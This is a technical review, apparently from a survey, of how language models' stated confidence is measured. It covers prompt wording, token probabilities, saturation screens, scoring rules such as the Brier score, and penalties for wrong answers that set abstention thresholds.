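| MMLU exam questions, GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

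The effect has the same direction everywhere, but its size depends heavily on the model. For percentages on the MMLU exam questions, it ranged from 1.5 points for the larger Llama model to 35.4 for the larger Qwen model. The prompts differed in wording as well as in the position of the answer. One asked how likely "your answer" was to be correct and the other asked about "the answer", which could explain part of the gap.

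Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's, because this lowered ECE on MMLU by 9.8 to 26.1 points, depending on how they asked for confidence. This improvement is little evidence that the models' confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. They asked about each of the four options in turn, so three quarters of the answers that the models rated were wrong. The four confidences should add up to 100%, but their total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when presented as the user's. With totals that high, almost anything that lowers the confidences will reduce ECE.

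Kim and Kang found a smaller preference when the model wasn't told who had written each answer. On questions that a model had got wrong, it gave its own wrong answer 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as it gave the correct answer. This may simply reflect what the model believes, but belief can't explain the gaps in the table, where the model rated identical answers.

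Putting the answer in the model's own turn is closer to ordinary use, where a user asks "are you sure?" about an answer the model gave. Putting it in the user's turn better suits a system in which one model checks answers from elsewhere.

### Comparing stated confidence with token probabilities

Researchers often test whether a model's stated confidence is better than the probabilities it assigns to its answer. The result can depend on the prompt they use when reading those probabilities. Kim and Kang read the token probability of the same answers after different prompts, and the table compares it with stated confidence for five open models on four datasets. Each answer's stated confidence and grade stay the same across prompts.

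| Text before the answer | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated confidence | Stated minus token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bare question, ending in "Answer:" | 0.568 | 0.702 | +0.134 |
| The question, with "Answer:" opening the reply | 0.549 | 0.702 | +0.153 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.702 | −0.019 |
| The full prompt that asked for a guess and a probability | 0.757 | 0.702 | −0.055 |

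From the same answers, an analyst who used the first row would conclude that models hold more information than their probabilities show, and one who used the last row would conclude the opposite. Across the 20 combinations of model and dataset, moving from the first prompt to the last changed the AUROC gap by 0.189 on average, while the gap itself had averaged only 0.145. The better signal switched in 8 of the 20, counting only cases where the statistical intervals excluded zero. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed changes at least as big.

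ECE was just as unstable, although the averages don't show it. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the full prompt, but within individual combinations the ECE gap moved by an average of 0.287, in a direction that depended largely on accuracy.

Part of the rise in token probability reflects which prompt produced the answer. Kim and Kang compared two answers from the same model to the same question, one written under the full prompt and the other after an instruction to give a short guess. The two answers had nearly equal probabilities after the bare question, but under the full prompt, the answer written under it scored 0.187 higher. A cut-off that works for answers scored under the prompt that produced them may therefore reject good answers that came from another prompt.

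Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that just adding the chat template, the hidden markup that separates a user's messages from the model's, raised the ECE of answer probabilities by an average of 2.7 points across six chat models.

No prompt gives a neutral reading of token probabilities. If a system will use them to decide whether to show an answer, it is sensible to measure them under the prompt that produced the answer, and the report should print that prompt in full. Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this difficulty because the answer is a single letter under any prompt. In that format, the AUROC gap changed by only 0.043 and the same signal was always better. But lettered options also make the prompt look like an exam, which is a problem when studying the effect of test cues.

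### Four checks on the number

An experimenter can run these checks on a pilot sample before comparing prompts. Their order matters because a confidence number that hardly varies will usually do badly on the later checks too.

| Check | What to calculate | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The share of answers at each value, and the share at 95% or above | Nearly all answers have the same value |
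| Discrimination | AUROC with its interval, and accuracy above and below a cut-off | The interval includes 0.5 |
| Stability across wordings | The average shift and the rank correlation, question by question | The order of the answers changes |
| Agreement with other signals | Rank correlation with token probability or agreement among samples, within each dataset | No relation, or one that disappears within datasets |

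A few hundred questions may be enough for the first check. When Cacioli split the trivia questions into random halves of 262, both halves gave the same classification for every model and prompt.

The pilot should also record how often the number is missing. In Cacioli's data, the program failed to extract a confidence number from 18.8% of replies with right answers and 10.1% of replies with wrong ones. Dropping those replies would make a model look less accurate than it is, and could distort a comparison if one prompt produced more such replies than another.

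### Spread

Cacioli tested directly for saturation, registering the hypotheses and thresholds publicly before collecting the data. Cacioli adapted the screening method from clinical psychology, where questionnaires include checks for people who give every item the same response.

The screen first splits confidence into high and low at 50%. It rejects a model if more than 95% of its responses fall on one side, or if the model uses fewer than three different confidence values. If any of the four combinations of high or low confidence and right or wrong answer occurs fewer than five times, there are too few data for a verdict. Otherwise, the screen rejects a model if at least half of its right answers have low confidence, or if at least 95% of its wrong answers have high confidence, with some allowance for sampling error.

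None of the seven models passed when asked for a percentage. Cacioli had predicted at least four failures. On average, 91.7% of responses stated a confidence of 95% or more, ranging from 72.4% to 96.8% across models. Two models never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 questions. None passed with the ten categories either, six of them because the prompt left too few usable responses.

The 50% cut-off is rather crude. A model that spread its confidence between 55% and 100% and ranked its answers well would fail the screen, because every response would count as high. That objection doesn't apply to these models, since most of their responses were at the ceiling, but anyone who adopts the screen should also look at the full distribution.

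The results also do not extend to all models. Cacioli tested compressed models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on one dataset, with one percentage prompt and no random sampling of words. Meyer and colleagues found high AUROCs for Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, which suggests that stated confidence can be far more informative in newer and larger models.

### Discrimination

Saturated confidence can still carry some information. The seven models that failed Cacioli's screen had AUROCs between 0.527 and 0.683, with the signal coming almost entirely from the few responses below the ceiling. But Cacioli argues that a deployed system can't act on a signal that is identical for 97% of inputs.

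A confidence number can still be useful when a model states 100% for most of its answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and states 100% confidence in 920 of them. If 64 of the other 80 answers are wrong, AUROC is only about 0.60. Yet withholding those 80 answers would remove 64 errors and only 16 right answers, raising accuracy on the rest from 70% to 74%. The number works as an occasional warning, but it can't rank the remaining 920 answers, 236 of which are wrong.

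A confidence score can also have a good AUROC without taking the answer into account. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depended only on how hard each question was, and it had almost perfect ECE and an AUROC of 0.83. Such a score would help decide which questions to send to a human expert, but it could not help choose between two answers to the same question.

Supplying answers of known quality can show whether a model's confidence depends on the answer or mostly on the question. Kim and Kang gave models either the correct answer or another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer received only 5.6 points more confidence on average. It got the higher number in 32% of pairs, the same number in 46% and the lower number in 22%. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, gives a score of 0.55, compared with an AUROC of 0.70 for the same models' stated confidence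 across different questions. The stated confidence therefore probably reflected, in large part, the difficulty of the question. Absurd answers did receive low confidence, with an average of 18% for a reference answer taken from an unrelated question.

Xia and colleagues found the same weakness in a different way. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how much more confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Stated confidence differed by 0.03 to 0.08 more, depending on the dataset, and P(True) by 0.18 to 0.28 more, so P(True) may be better for comparing candidate answers.

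### Stability and agreement with other signals

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports the least encouraging results on stability. It tested five Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions. The models expressed confidence as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer would lose two points. The study set in advance a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 between each pair of formats. The correlations were 0.126 between number and label, −0.069 between number and choice, and 0.247 between label and choice.

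Saturation explains some of this, because the models gave a number of 90 or higher in 87% of cases, and a score that barely varies can't correlate strongly with other measures. The choice between answering and passing also differs from a confidence score because it depends partly on how the model responds to the penalty. Comparing two wordings of the same numerical request would be a fairer test of stability. Still, the results are a good reason not to treat numbers, labels and decisions as interchangeable.

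The study then compared stated confidence with two other signals. One was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other was agreement among ten sampled answers. Its analysis uses resolution, which measures how far accuracy in each confidence group departs from overall accuracy $\overline{\mathrm{acc}}$:

$$\text{resolution}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\overline{\mathrm{acc}}\bigr)^2$$

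If a model gets 60% of its answers right, dividing the answers into two equal groups with accuracies of 70% and 50% gives a resolution of 0.01, while accuracies of 90% and 30% give 0.09. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score. The table gives the results for the 842 questions on which all three signals were available. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
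|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, from the five labels | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe of internal activations | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence ranks first by ECE but last by both of the other measures. The low ECE followed a recalibration step that moved stated confidence towards average accuracy. In nine of the ten combinations of model and task, the recalibrated number never exceeded 50%.

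A high correlation between stated confidence and the probe can be misleading when tasks are pooled. In the same data, the correlation was only 0.086 before recalibration. After recalibration within each combination of model and task, the pooled correlation was 0.83. Most of that increase reflects differences in difficulty between the combinations, since both signals are low for hard tasks and high for easy ones. An experimenter should therefore calculate the correlation within each dataset, where easy and hard tasks are not mixed.

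It also helps to compare any signal with a baseline that uses only the question. The study trained its probes to predict whether a model's ten samples would disagree. For factual questions, the probes first worked in very early layers, but in 9 of 11 cases, a classifier that used only the words in the question did at least as well as the probe at the first layer where it worked. The probes' early success therefore may not show that the model has already computed whether it can recall a fact.

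### Where inflated confidence comes from

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked inside two models with 3 billion parameters to find what raises stated confidence. Each model answered a question and then, in a second turn, gave a confidence from 0 to 99. To measure the model's tendency to give high numbers, they took the scores it assigned to possible numbers just before it wrote one, and subtracted the average for low numbers such as 10 and 20 from the average for high numbers such as 80 and 90.

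They then replaced wrong answers with the correct ones, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. They kept the cases in which this sharply reduced the model's tendency to give high numbers, and traced which parts of the network were responsible. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the difference. Removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74% to 79% of the tendency, and much the same components appeared across datasets.

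Zhao and colleagues ran a check on one of the models that bears directly on validity. They replaced its wrong answer with the correct answer, another valid form of the correct answer, a plausible wrong answer or an unrelated phrase of similar length. The model's tendency towards high numbers fell by 8.50, 8.24, 7.71 and 8.68 units respectively. The model was apparently confident in whatever it had said itself, and its confidence fell by almost the same amount whether the replacement was right or wrong. The method selects cases in which a replacement lowers confidence, so this may not hold for all of the model's errors. The result fits the weak response to supplied answers that Kim and Kang found.

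Turning down these components improved calibration. For the Llama model on PopQA, completely overriding them cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and the Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. A gentler adjustment left ECE higher, at 0.063, but gave a better Brier score of 0.146. The answers were the same in both cases, so the stronger intervention probably made the confidence scores less able to separate right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues did not report AUROC, which would have measured this directly.

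### Can a number that changes with wording still be useful?

Stated confidence can still be informative even though it changes with the wording. A change of wording can shift every number and leave AUROC the same, as the uniform 15-point fall did in the earlier example. In that case, only the cut-off for trusting an answer has to change.

Zhao and colleagues found some evidence that the model uses much the same mechanism for different wordings of the request for confidence. They rephrased the request in three ways and repeated their search. Six to eight of the ten most important components were the same as before, although the average effect of replacing the answer ranged from 3.35 to 10.63 units.

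Even a low correlation between two wordings doesn't prove that either is useless. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, that each wording has an AUROC of 0.70, and that scores follow a bell curve of the same width among right answers as among wrong ones. The centres of the two curves are then $d=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.70)\approx0.74$ standard deviations apart, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to a position on the standard bell curve. If the two wordings make unrelated errors, their correlation is

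$$r=\frac{d^2/4}{1+d^2/4}\approx0.12$$

That is close to the correlation between numbers and labels in the Qwen2.5 models. In this example both wordings are moderately useful, and averaging their scores would raise AUROC to 0.77. The example doesn't prove that the Qwen2.5 formats were useful, and it is a poor fit for the negative correlation between numbers and choices, where at least one format probably discriminated poorly. Calculating AUROC separately for each wording shows whether that wording is useful, which a correlation can't establish.

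A confidence number can be stable without being good. A model that always says 95% has perfect robustness. On PopQA, the stated confidence of the models Xia and colleagues tested had a robustness of 0.98 to rewording of the request for an answer, but an ECE of 0.61 and an AUROC of only 0.66.

Even if a model's stated confidence depends on how the request is worded, an experimenter can measure the effect of a scoring cue by keeping the wording the same with and without the cue. Suppose one wording gives an average of 92% and another gives 83%. If adding a line about scoring lowers the averages to 89% and 80%, the cue has lowered confidence by three percentage points under both wordings, even though the wordings differ by nine. If the line lowered confidence under one wording and raised it under the other, the experimenter could only report a separate effect for each wording.

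## Telling the model that its answers or confidence will be scored

An experimenter can keep the wording of the confidence request fixed, add a line about scoring, and see whether the model's stated confidence changes. The line can say that either the answer or the confidence will be scored. "A wrong answer loses 10 points" gives a model a reason to abstain, but no reason to state a different confidence. "I will score your confidence by its squared error" gives it a reason to state whatever confidence scores best, so the effect should depend on the scoring rule.

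### Why a truth-rewarding rule should change nothing

Suppose an agent thinks its answer has probability $p$ of being right and reports a confidence of $q$. The Brier score gives a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the answer is right and $q^2$ if it is wrong, so the agent expects a penalty of

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report. The squared difference is zero when $q=p$ and positive otherwise, so the agent's expected penalty is lowest when it reports the probability it believes. An agent that is 70% sure expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

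An agent that already reports its true probability therefore gains nothing by changing the number when it learns of the rule. If the number does change, either the old or the new number is not the agent's true probability, or the mention of scoring made the agent think harder and revise the probability itself. The rule also does not make $p$ accurate. An agent that thinks it is 90% sure, but is right 60% of the time, should still report 90%.

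An unchanged number is hard to interpret too, because a model that ignored the scoring line would produce the same result as a perfectly truthful one. A different rule can help to separate them. If the penalty is the absolute error, $1-q$ for a right answer and $q$ for a wrong one, the agent expects

$$p(1-q)+(1-p)q=p+q(1-2p)$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so the best report is 100% if $p$ is above one half and 0% if it is below. An agent that is 70% sure can cut its expected penalty from 0.42 to 0.30 by reporting 100%. A model that follows the stated rule should therefore report different confidence levels under the two rules, while one that reacts to any talk of scoring should report similar ones.

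*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a multiple-choice benchmark that uses the Brier score, says this scoring rule aligns incentives with honest reporting. But an incentive can affect a reply only if the prompt mentions it or training has already instilled it.

### Brier-score instructions compared with silence

Very few studies have compared telling a model that a Brier score will apply with saying nothing about scoring. The most direct test is a side experiment by Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They described a patient and asked for the probability of a condition, such as structural heart disease or diabetes. In a second version, they opened the prompt with "IMPORTANT", said that the mean squared error rule would apply, explained the rule in a sentence and asked for the model's "best probability estimate", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

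They used 200 cases from each of four medical tasks and repeated each request five times. The table compares the typical difference between the two prompts (the root-mean-square difference) with the spread of repeated replies to the standard prompt. Both are averages over the four tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Spread of repeated replies | Difference between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.110 | 0.108 |
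| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.089 | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 |

For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, announcing the rule changed the probabilities no more than asking again did. Llama 4 Scout's probabilities changed much more. If its replies were equally noisy under both prompts, random variation would account for a difference of about 0.14, and the observed difference of 0.218 would imply a typical shift of about 17 percentage points. The contrast was greatest on the diabetes questions, where repeated replies had a spread of 0.040 but the two prompts differed by 0.252.

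The comparison with noise is only approximate. Two independent replies should differ by more than the spread of either one, but for GPT-5 at high reasoning they differ by less. Either the paired replies were not independent or the two columns were calculated slightly differently. This discrepancy could hide a small effect in the first three models, but it can't explain the result for Llama.

A root-mean-square difference has no direction, so these figures do not show whether Llama's probabilities rose or fell, or whether they became better calibrated. The study also had no control prompt with an unrelated line of similar length, so Llama may have responded to the word "IMPORTANT" or to the request for a best estimate rather than to the scoring rule. Llama was also estimating how likely a patient was to have a condition, which is a different task from rating an answer it has just given.

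Yamin and colleagues also separately asked each model to diagnose the patient or defer, and tested whether adding this decision to the stated probability helped predict the true condition. It reduced prediction error by 15% on average for Llama and by 5% to 6% for the other models. This suggests that Llama's stated probabilities left out information that it used in its decisions, so a prompt had more room to improve them. But with only four model settings, the link between the two results could easily be a coincidence.

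Yamin and colleagues also wrote a prompt announcing absolute error, which differs from the squared-error prompt only in how it describes the rule, but their comparison of prompts covers only squared error. Running both prompts would show whether Llama responded to the specific rule or just to being told that there was one.

### Payoffs for answers and a better-calibrated number

A model's stated confidence can be better calibrated when its prompt includes a scoring rule for answers, even though the rule doesn't score the confidence itself. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) built a prompt that contained a request for confidence, a set of payoffs, and five principles such as "Do not make assumptions without evidence." A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. When GPT-5 mini abstained, a second prompt required it to give a best guess with a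 confidence, so every question had an answer and a confidence.

The table shows what happened on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, when they removed one part at a time.

| Prompt | Answered at first | ECE and Brier score, all questions | ECE and Brier score, answered at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts | 56% | 0.10, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.21 |
| Without payoffs | 76% | 0.17, 0.24 | 0.21, 0.25 |
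| Without principles | 68% | 0.12, 0.19 | 0.15, 0.21 |

Calibration was clearly worse without the payoffs, while removing the principles made little difference. But with the payoffs, 44% of the confidence numbers came from the second prompt, after the model had said "I don't know", compared with 24% without them. Confidence in these forced guesses was often low, with a peak near 30% under the full prompt. The model may give a low number to be consistent with having just said it doesn't know, which would improve calibration on questions it mostly gets wrong.

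Comparing only the questions the model answered in its first reply avoids the second prompt, but the two sets of questions differ. When the prompt included payoffs, the model answered fewer questions, and its answers were more often right. To isolate the effect of payoffs on stated confidence, an experimenter could require an answer and a confidence in the first reply under both prompts, and tell the model that the points apply to a separate decision about whether to submit the answer.

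The result may also not extend to other models. Zong and colleagues added the parts step by step for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For both, ECE improved most when they added the principles, which appeal to truthfulness and responsibility, rather than when they added the reward for abstaining.

Betting is another way to attach consequences to confidence. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes a pilot study in which models staked a fictional currency on yes-or-no predictions and saw a running score. Accuracy was slightly higher with betting than without, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Predictions backed by 40,000 coins or more were right about 99% of the time, while those with tiny stakes were much less reliable. The size of a bet is therefore an informative signal of confidence. However, predictions made without betting had no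 stakes for comparison, so the pilot doesn't show that betting makes a model more candid.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100 points

The RiskEval experiment in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* tested whether the size of the penalty for a wrong answer affects how confident models say they are or how often they abstain. Ten models received questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned zero, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points depending on the prompt.

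Average stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty for wrong answers. For every model and benchmark, the average at penalties of 10 or more was within 2.5 percentage points of the average across all penalties. The overall average includes the heavy penalties, so this comparison understates the gap between light and heavy penalties, but if half of the settings were heavy, that gap would still be at most 5 points. The models rarely abstained, even when one wrong answer could cancel the gains from 100 right ones.

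Only the flat abstention rate is a failure. A truthful model should state the same confidence at every penalty, because the penalty for an error does not change the chance that an answer is right. The paper calls this stability desirable, but it is weak evidence of truthfulness, because a model that always stated 90% would be just as stable. The stated confidence was also far from accurate on the hardest benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, where ECE at heavy penalties ranged from 0.47 to 0.85.

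To compare confidence with decisions, the experiment used a measure called policy consistency. When a wrong answer loses λ points, a model with confidence $c$ expects to gain from answering only if $c$ is at least λ/(1+λ). This cut-off is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100. Policy consistency is the share of decisions that agree with it:

$$\mathrm{PC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[d_i=\mathbf{1}\!\left(c_i\ge\tfrac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\right)\right]$$

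Here $d_i$ is 1 if the model answers question $i$ and 0 if it abstains, and the symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition after it holds and 0 otherwise. At a penalty of 10, a model that states 85% confidence and answers counts as inconsistent, even if its answer is right. The table gives results for Humanity's Last Exam.

| Model | Confidence, all penalties | Confidence, penalties of 10 or more | Consistency, all penalties | Consistency, penalties of 10 or more |
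|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5% | 84.7% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 93.4% | 93.5% | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.6% | 88.8% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 mini | 68.7% | 67.0% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51.2% | 50.6% | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 77.3% | 76.1% | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Consistency fell at heavy penalties because the cut-off rose while the models kept answering. High consistency is not always a good sign, since a model that always claims certainty and always answers would be perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest consistency of the ten models at heavy penalties, probably because it often claimed near-certainty, which makes answering look justified. But its ECE was 0.73 and it lost many points.

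A low policy consistency score can be equally misleading. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5 nano stated an average confidence of 81% at heavy penalties but almost always answered, so its consistency was only 0.02. It was underconfident on these easy problems, and answering earned it slightly more points than following its stated confidence would have. Policy consistency therefore has to be interpreted alongside a measure of calibration.

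Another prompt in the experiment told models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, and to reply ABSTAIN if they were not confident enough. Confidence, abstention and consistency stayed close to their earlier values, which makes it less likely that the models had overlooked the option to abstain.

RiskEval's prompt with the added instruction also states the points, and the only other published prompts are for separate models that extract and grade the answers. RiskEval therefore has no condition in which the model isn't told about the scoring, and its results show only the effect of changing the size of the penalty.

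### Feedback, nonsense and an instruction to be accurate

Results from an experiment with praise, criticism and nonsense give an idea of how much the tone of an added line can matter. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B on eight classification tasks, with three versions of each kind of remark. One critical remark described a last answer as "full of mistakes", the praise included "You are a genius", and one irrelevant remark was about discussing philosophy with a toaster.

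The table gives average confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. The p-values come from paired tests across combinations of model and task.

| Text added | Average confidence | Change | p-value for the change | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | | | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | +0.18 | 0.028 | 0.15 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | +0.23 | 0.021 | 0.18 |
| Praise | 8.81 | +0.38 | 0.001 | 0.13 |
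| Instruction to report accurately | 8.40 | −0.03 | 0.79 | 0.22 |

Criticism raised confidence by slightly less than the irrelevant remarks did, so its content had no apparent effect. Praise raised it by 0.15 more than the irrelevant remarks did, or 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. A study that compared criticism only with the original prompt would have found a significant effect and might have wrongly concluded that negative feedback makes models more confident.

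The instruction to report accurately told the models to make their confidence match "the softmax probabilities from your final-layer logits", meaning the probabilities the model computes just before choosing a word. It had no significant effect, but the experiment could have missed a small one. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval of about −0.28 to +0.21, so a drop equivalent to nearly 3 points on a 100-point scale is still possible. The instruction is also unusual because a model may not be able to read and report its own word probabilities. Its failure to do so is weak evidence of how it would respond to "I will check how accurate your confidence is".

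The choice of models is another limitation. Their names and the worked examples in the prompts suggest that they were base models, which learn to continue text and have not been trained to follow instructions. A base model might well treat the instruction as just another sentence. Chat models trained to please users could respond more to both the instruction and the remarks.

In the instruction-tuned models that Zhang and colleagues tested, asking for a number barely changed accuracy, which was 0.367 with the request and 0.370 without it (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The request therefore seems safe as a baseline to which an experimenter can add a scoring line, at least for classification tasks like these.

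### What happens when people learn the rule

Economists have long asked people for probabilities using rules that reward truthful reports, and their experience suggests that explaining such a rule can backfire. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) asked students to report the chance that a randomly chosen urn was red. They told the students the correct probability in advance, for example 8 in 10, so students only had to repeat it to report honestly.

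The report determined the chance of winning $8. A student who reported $q$ won with probability $1-(1-q)^2$ if the urn was red and $1-q^2$ if it was blue. The overall chance of winning is 1 minus the expected Brier penalty, so by the earlier derivation, honest reporting maximizes it. If the true probability of red is 80%, reporting 80% gives an 84% chance of winning.

All the students read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of the prize. One group saw no figures for that chance. A second group saw the exact chance of winning for each possible report and each color, and a third saw the same figures and had a calculator that combined the two chances into one. The table shows how often the reported probability differed from the correct one.

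| Information about payoffs | All reports | Correct probability 50% | Correct probability 20%, 30%, 70% or 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| Exact chances and calculator | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Showing the exact figures nearly doubled the rate of false reports, and most of the additional false reports were shifted towards 50%. A fourth group started without the figures but learned after each round what chance of winning it had received for its reports. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

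The payoffs help explain why. If the true probability is 80%, reporting 70% lowers the chance of winning from 96% to 91% if the urn is red but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. The overall chance falls by just one percentage point. Some students apparently accepted that loss for a better chance if the urn was blue, and one explained that a report of 50% secured a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn came up. The calculator reduced false reports by showing the overall chance, which suggests that difficulty combining the two chances also contributed to them.

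The bias was large enough to change a study's conclusion. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition, men were more overconfident than women if participants had no payoff figures, but the gap disappeared when they had them. A scoring line could likewise hide a difference between two language models if it pulled both sets of confidence numbers towards the middle.

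*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards 50%, which checks the calculations but adds no new evidence. An online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon points in a similar direction. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, it found that rules that reward truth in theory did not always produce better data than simply asking. But Danz and colleagues cite earlier studies in which paying people for accuracy improved their reports. The problem in their own experiment came from the payoff figures, since the groups with and without them faced the same incentives.

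### What carries over to language models

A reported probability that is 10 percentage points off worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01 for any agent, so the rule gives a model little reason to correct small distortions. Experiments should also test the statement "Your best score comes from reporting your true probability" separately from a table of penalties, because the two could affect a model differently.

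The explanation for the students' behavior may not apply to models, because the students were choosing between chances of winning real money, while a model promised points in a prompt receives nothing. Yamin and colleagues note that it is difficult to give a model a credible incentive in a simulation. A model might still move its confidence towards 50% because its training text includes people hedging when they are graded, but none of these experiments tests that.

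If models did show the same bias, it could easily be mistaken for an improvement, because lowering every confidence score reduces ECE in an overconfident model even if the model reports its confidence less honestly. The bias was plainly an error among the students because everyone knew the correct probability.

An experimenter can recreate that advantage by including questions with known probabilities. For example, the experimenter might tell the model that an urn holds eight red balls and two blue ones, and ask how likely a random draw is to be red. Most current models should answer 80%. If adding a line about Brier scoring to the prompt moves the answer to 70%, the line has distorted the model's stated confidence, and any fall in confidence it causes on trivia questions may be a distortion too.

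The same urn can test whether the model uses the rule. An agent told to minimise its expected absolute error should report 100%, whereas under squared error it should stay at 80%. The prompt should ask for the number with the lowest expected penalty. If it announces absolute error but asks for the "best probability estimate", the two instructions conflict, and a model that answers 80% may be following the request for an estimate. A model that passes this test understands the rules well enough for its response to a Brier-score line on ordinary questions to be informative.

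## Stated penalties and the decision to answer or abstain

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer determines when a model should say "I don't know". An experimenter who can estimate how likely each answer is to be right can therefore check whether the model answers and abstains when it should.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and abstaining scores zero. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score from giving it is

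$$p-(1-p)L$$

This is positive when $p(1+L)$ is greater than $L$, so answering beats abstaining when

$$p>t=\frac{L}{1+L}$$

The correctness threshold $t$ is 0.75 when the penalty is 3. An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.2, so the model should answer. Penalties of 1 and 9 set thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, and with no penalty the model should always answer.

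A prompt can also state this rule as a reward for abstaining, with one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and $t$ points for abstaining. Both versions have the same best decision, but the scores look very different. A model that scores −1.50 with a penalty of 9 would score 0.75 on the reward scale, where always abstaining scores 0.90.

If a prompt states both a penalty for wrong answers and a confidence threshold for answering, the two have to match. Moon noticed that the 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* paired a penalty of 2 with a 75% threshold, although a penalty of 2 implies a threshold of 67%. A model with an answer that is 70% likely to be right could not follow both, because it should answer under the penalty but abstain under the stated threshold.

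Always abstaining is a useful baseline because it scores zero. A model scores above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is higher than $t$. A negative score at a penalty of 3 therefore means fewer than 75% of its answers were right.

### Four leading models with the rule hidden and stated

Kalai and colleagues say a question has an open rubric if it states its scoring rule and a closed rubric if it doesn't. They tested four leading models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions. In the open version for a 75% threshold, they added the instruction "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and told the models that an abstention would count as 75% correct.

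The table gives the average score per question on the penalty scale. The stated-rule scores at penalties of 3 and 9 are the published scores as Moon quotes them. The hidden-rule scores at those penalties are approximate because they are calculated from the shares of right and wrong replies to the plain questions.

| Model | Penalty 1, hidden | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 3, hidden | Penalty 3, stated | Penalty 9, hidden | Penalty 9, stated |
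|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | −0.13 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | −0.83 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.92 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | −0.53 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

Stating the scoring rule improved every score, and the gain was much larger at heavy penalties. When Grok 4 saw only the question, it abstained about 4% of the time, and its replies would have lost nearly a point per question at a penalty of 3. With the rule in the prompt, it lost 0.17 points per question. In ordinary use, people type only the question, so a score measured with the rule in the prompt makes Grok 4 look considerably more careful than it is for them. The difference is smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, which got 71% of the questions right without the rule and had less to gain from abstaining.

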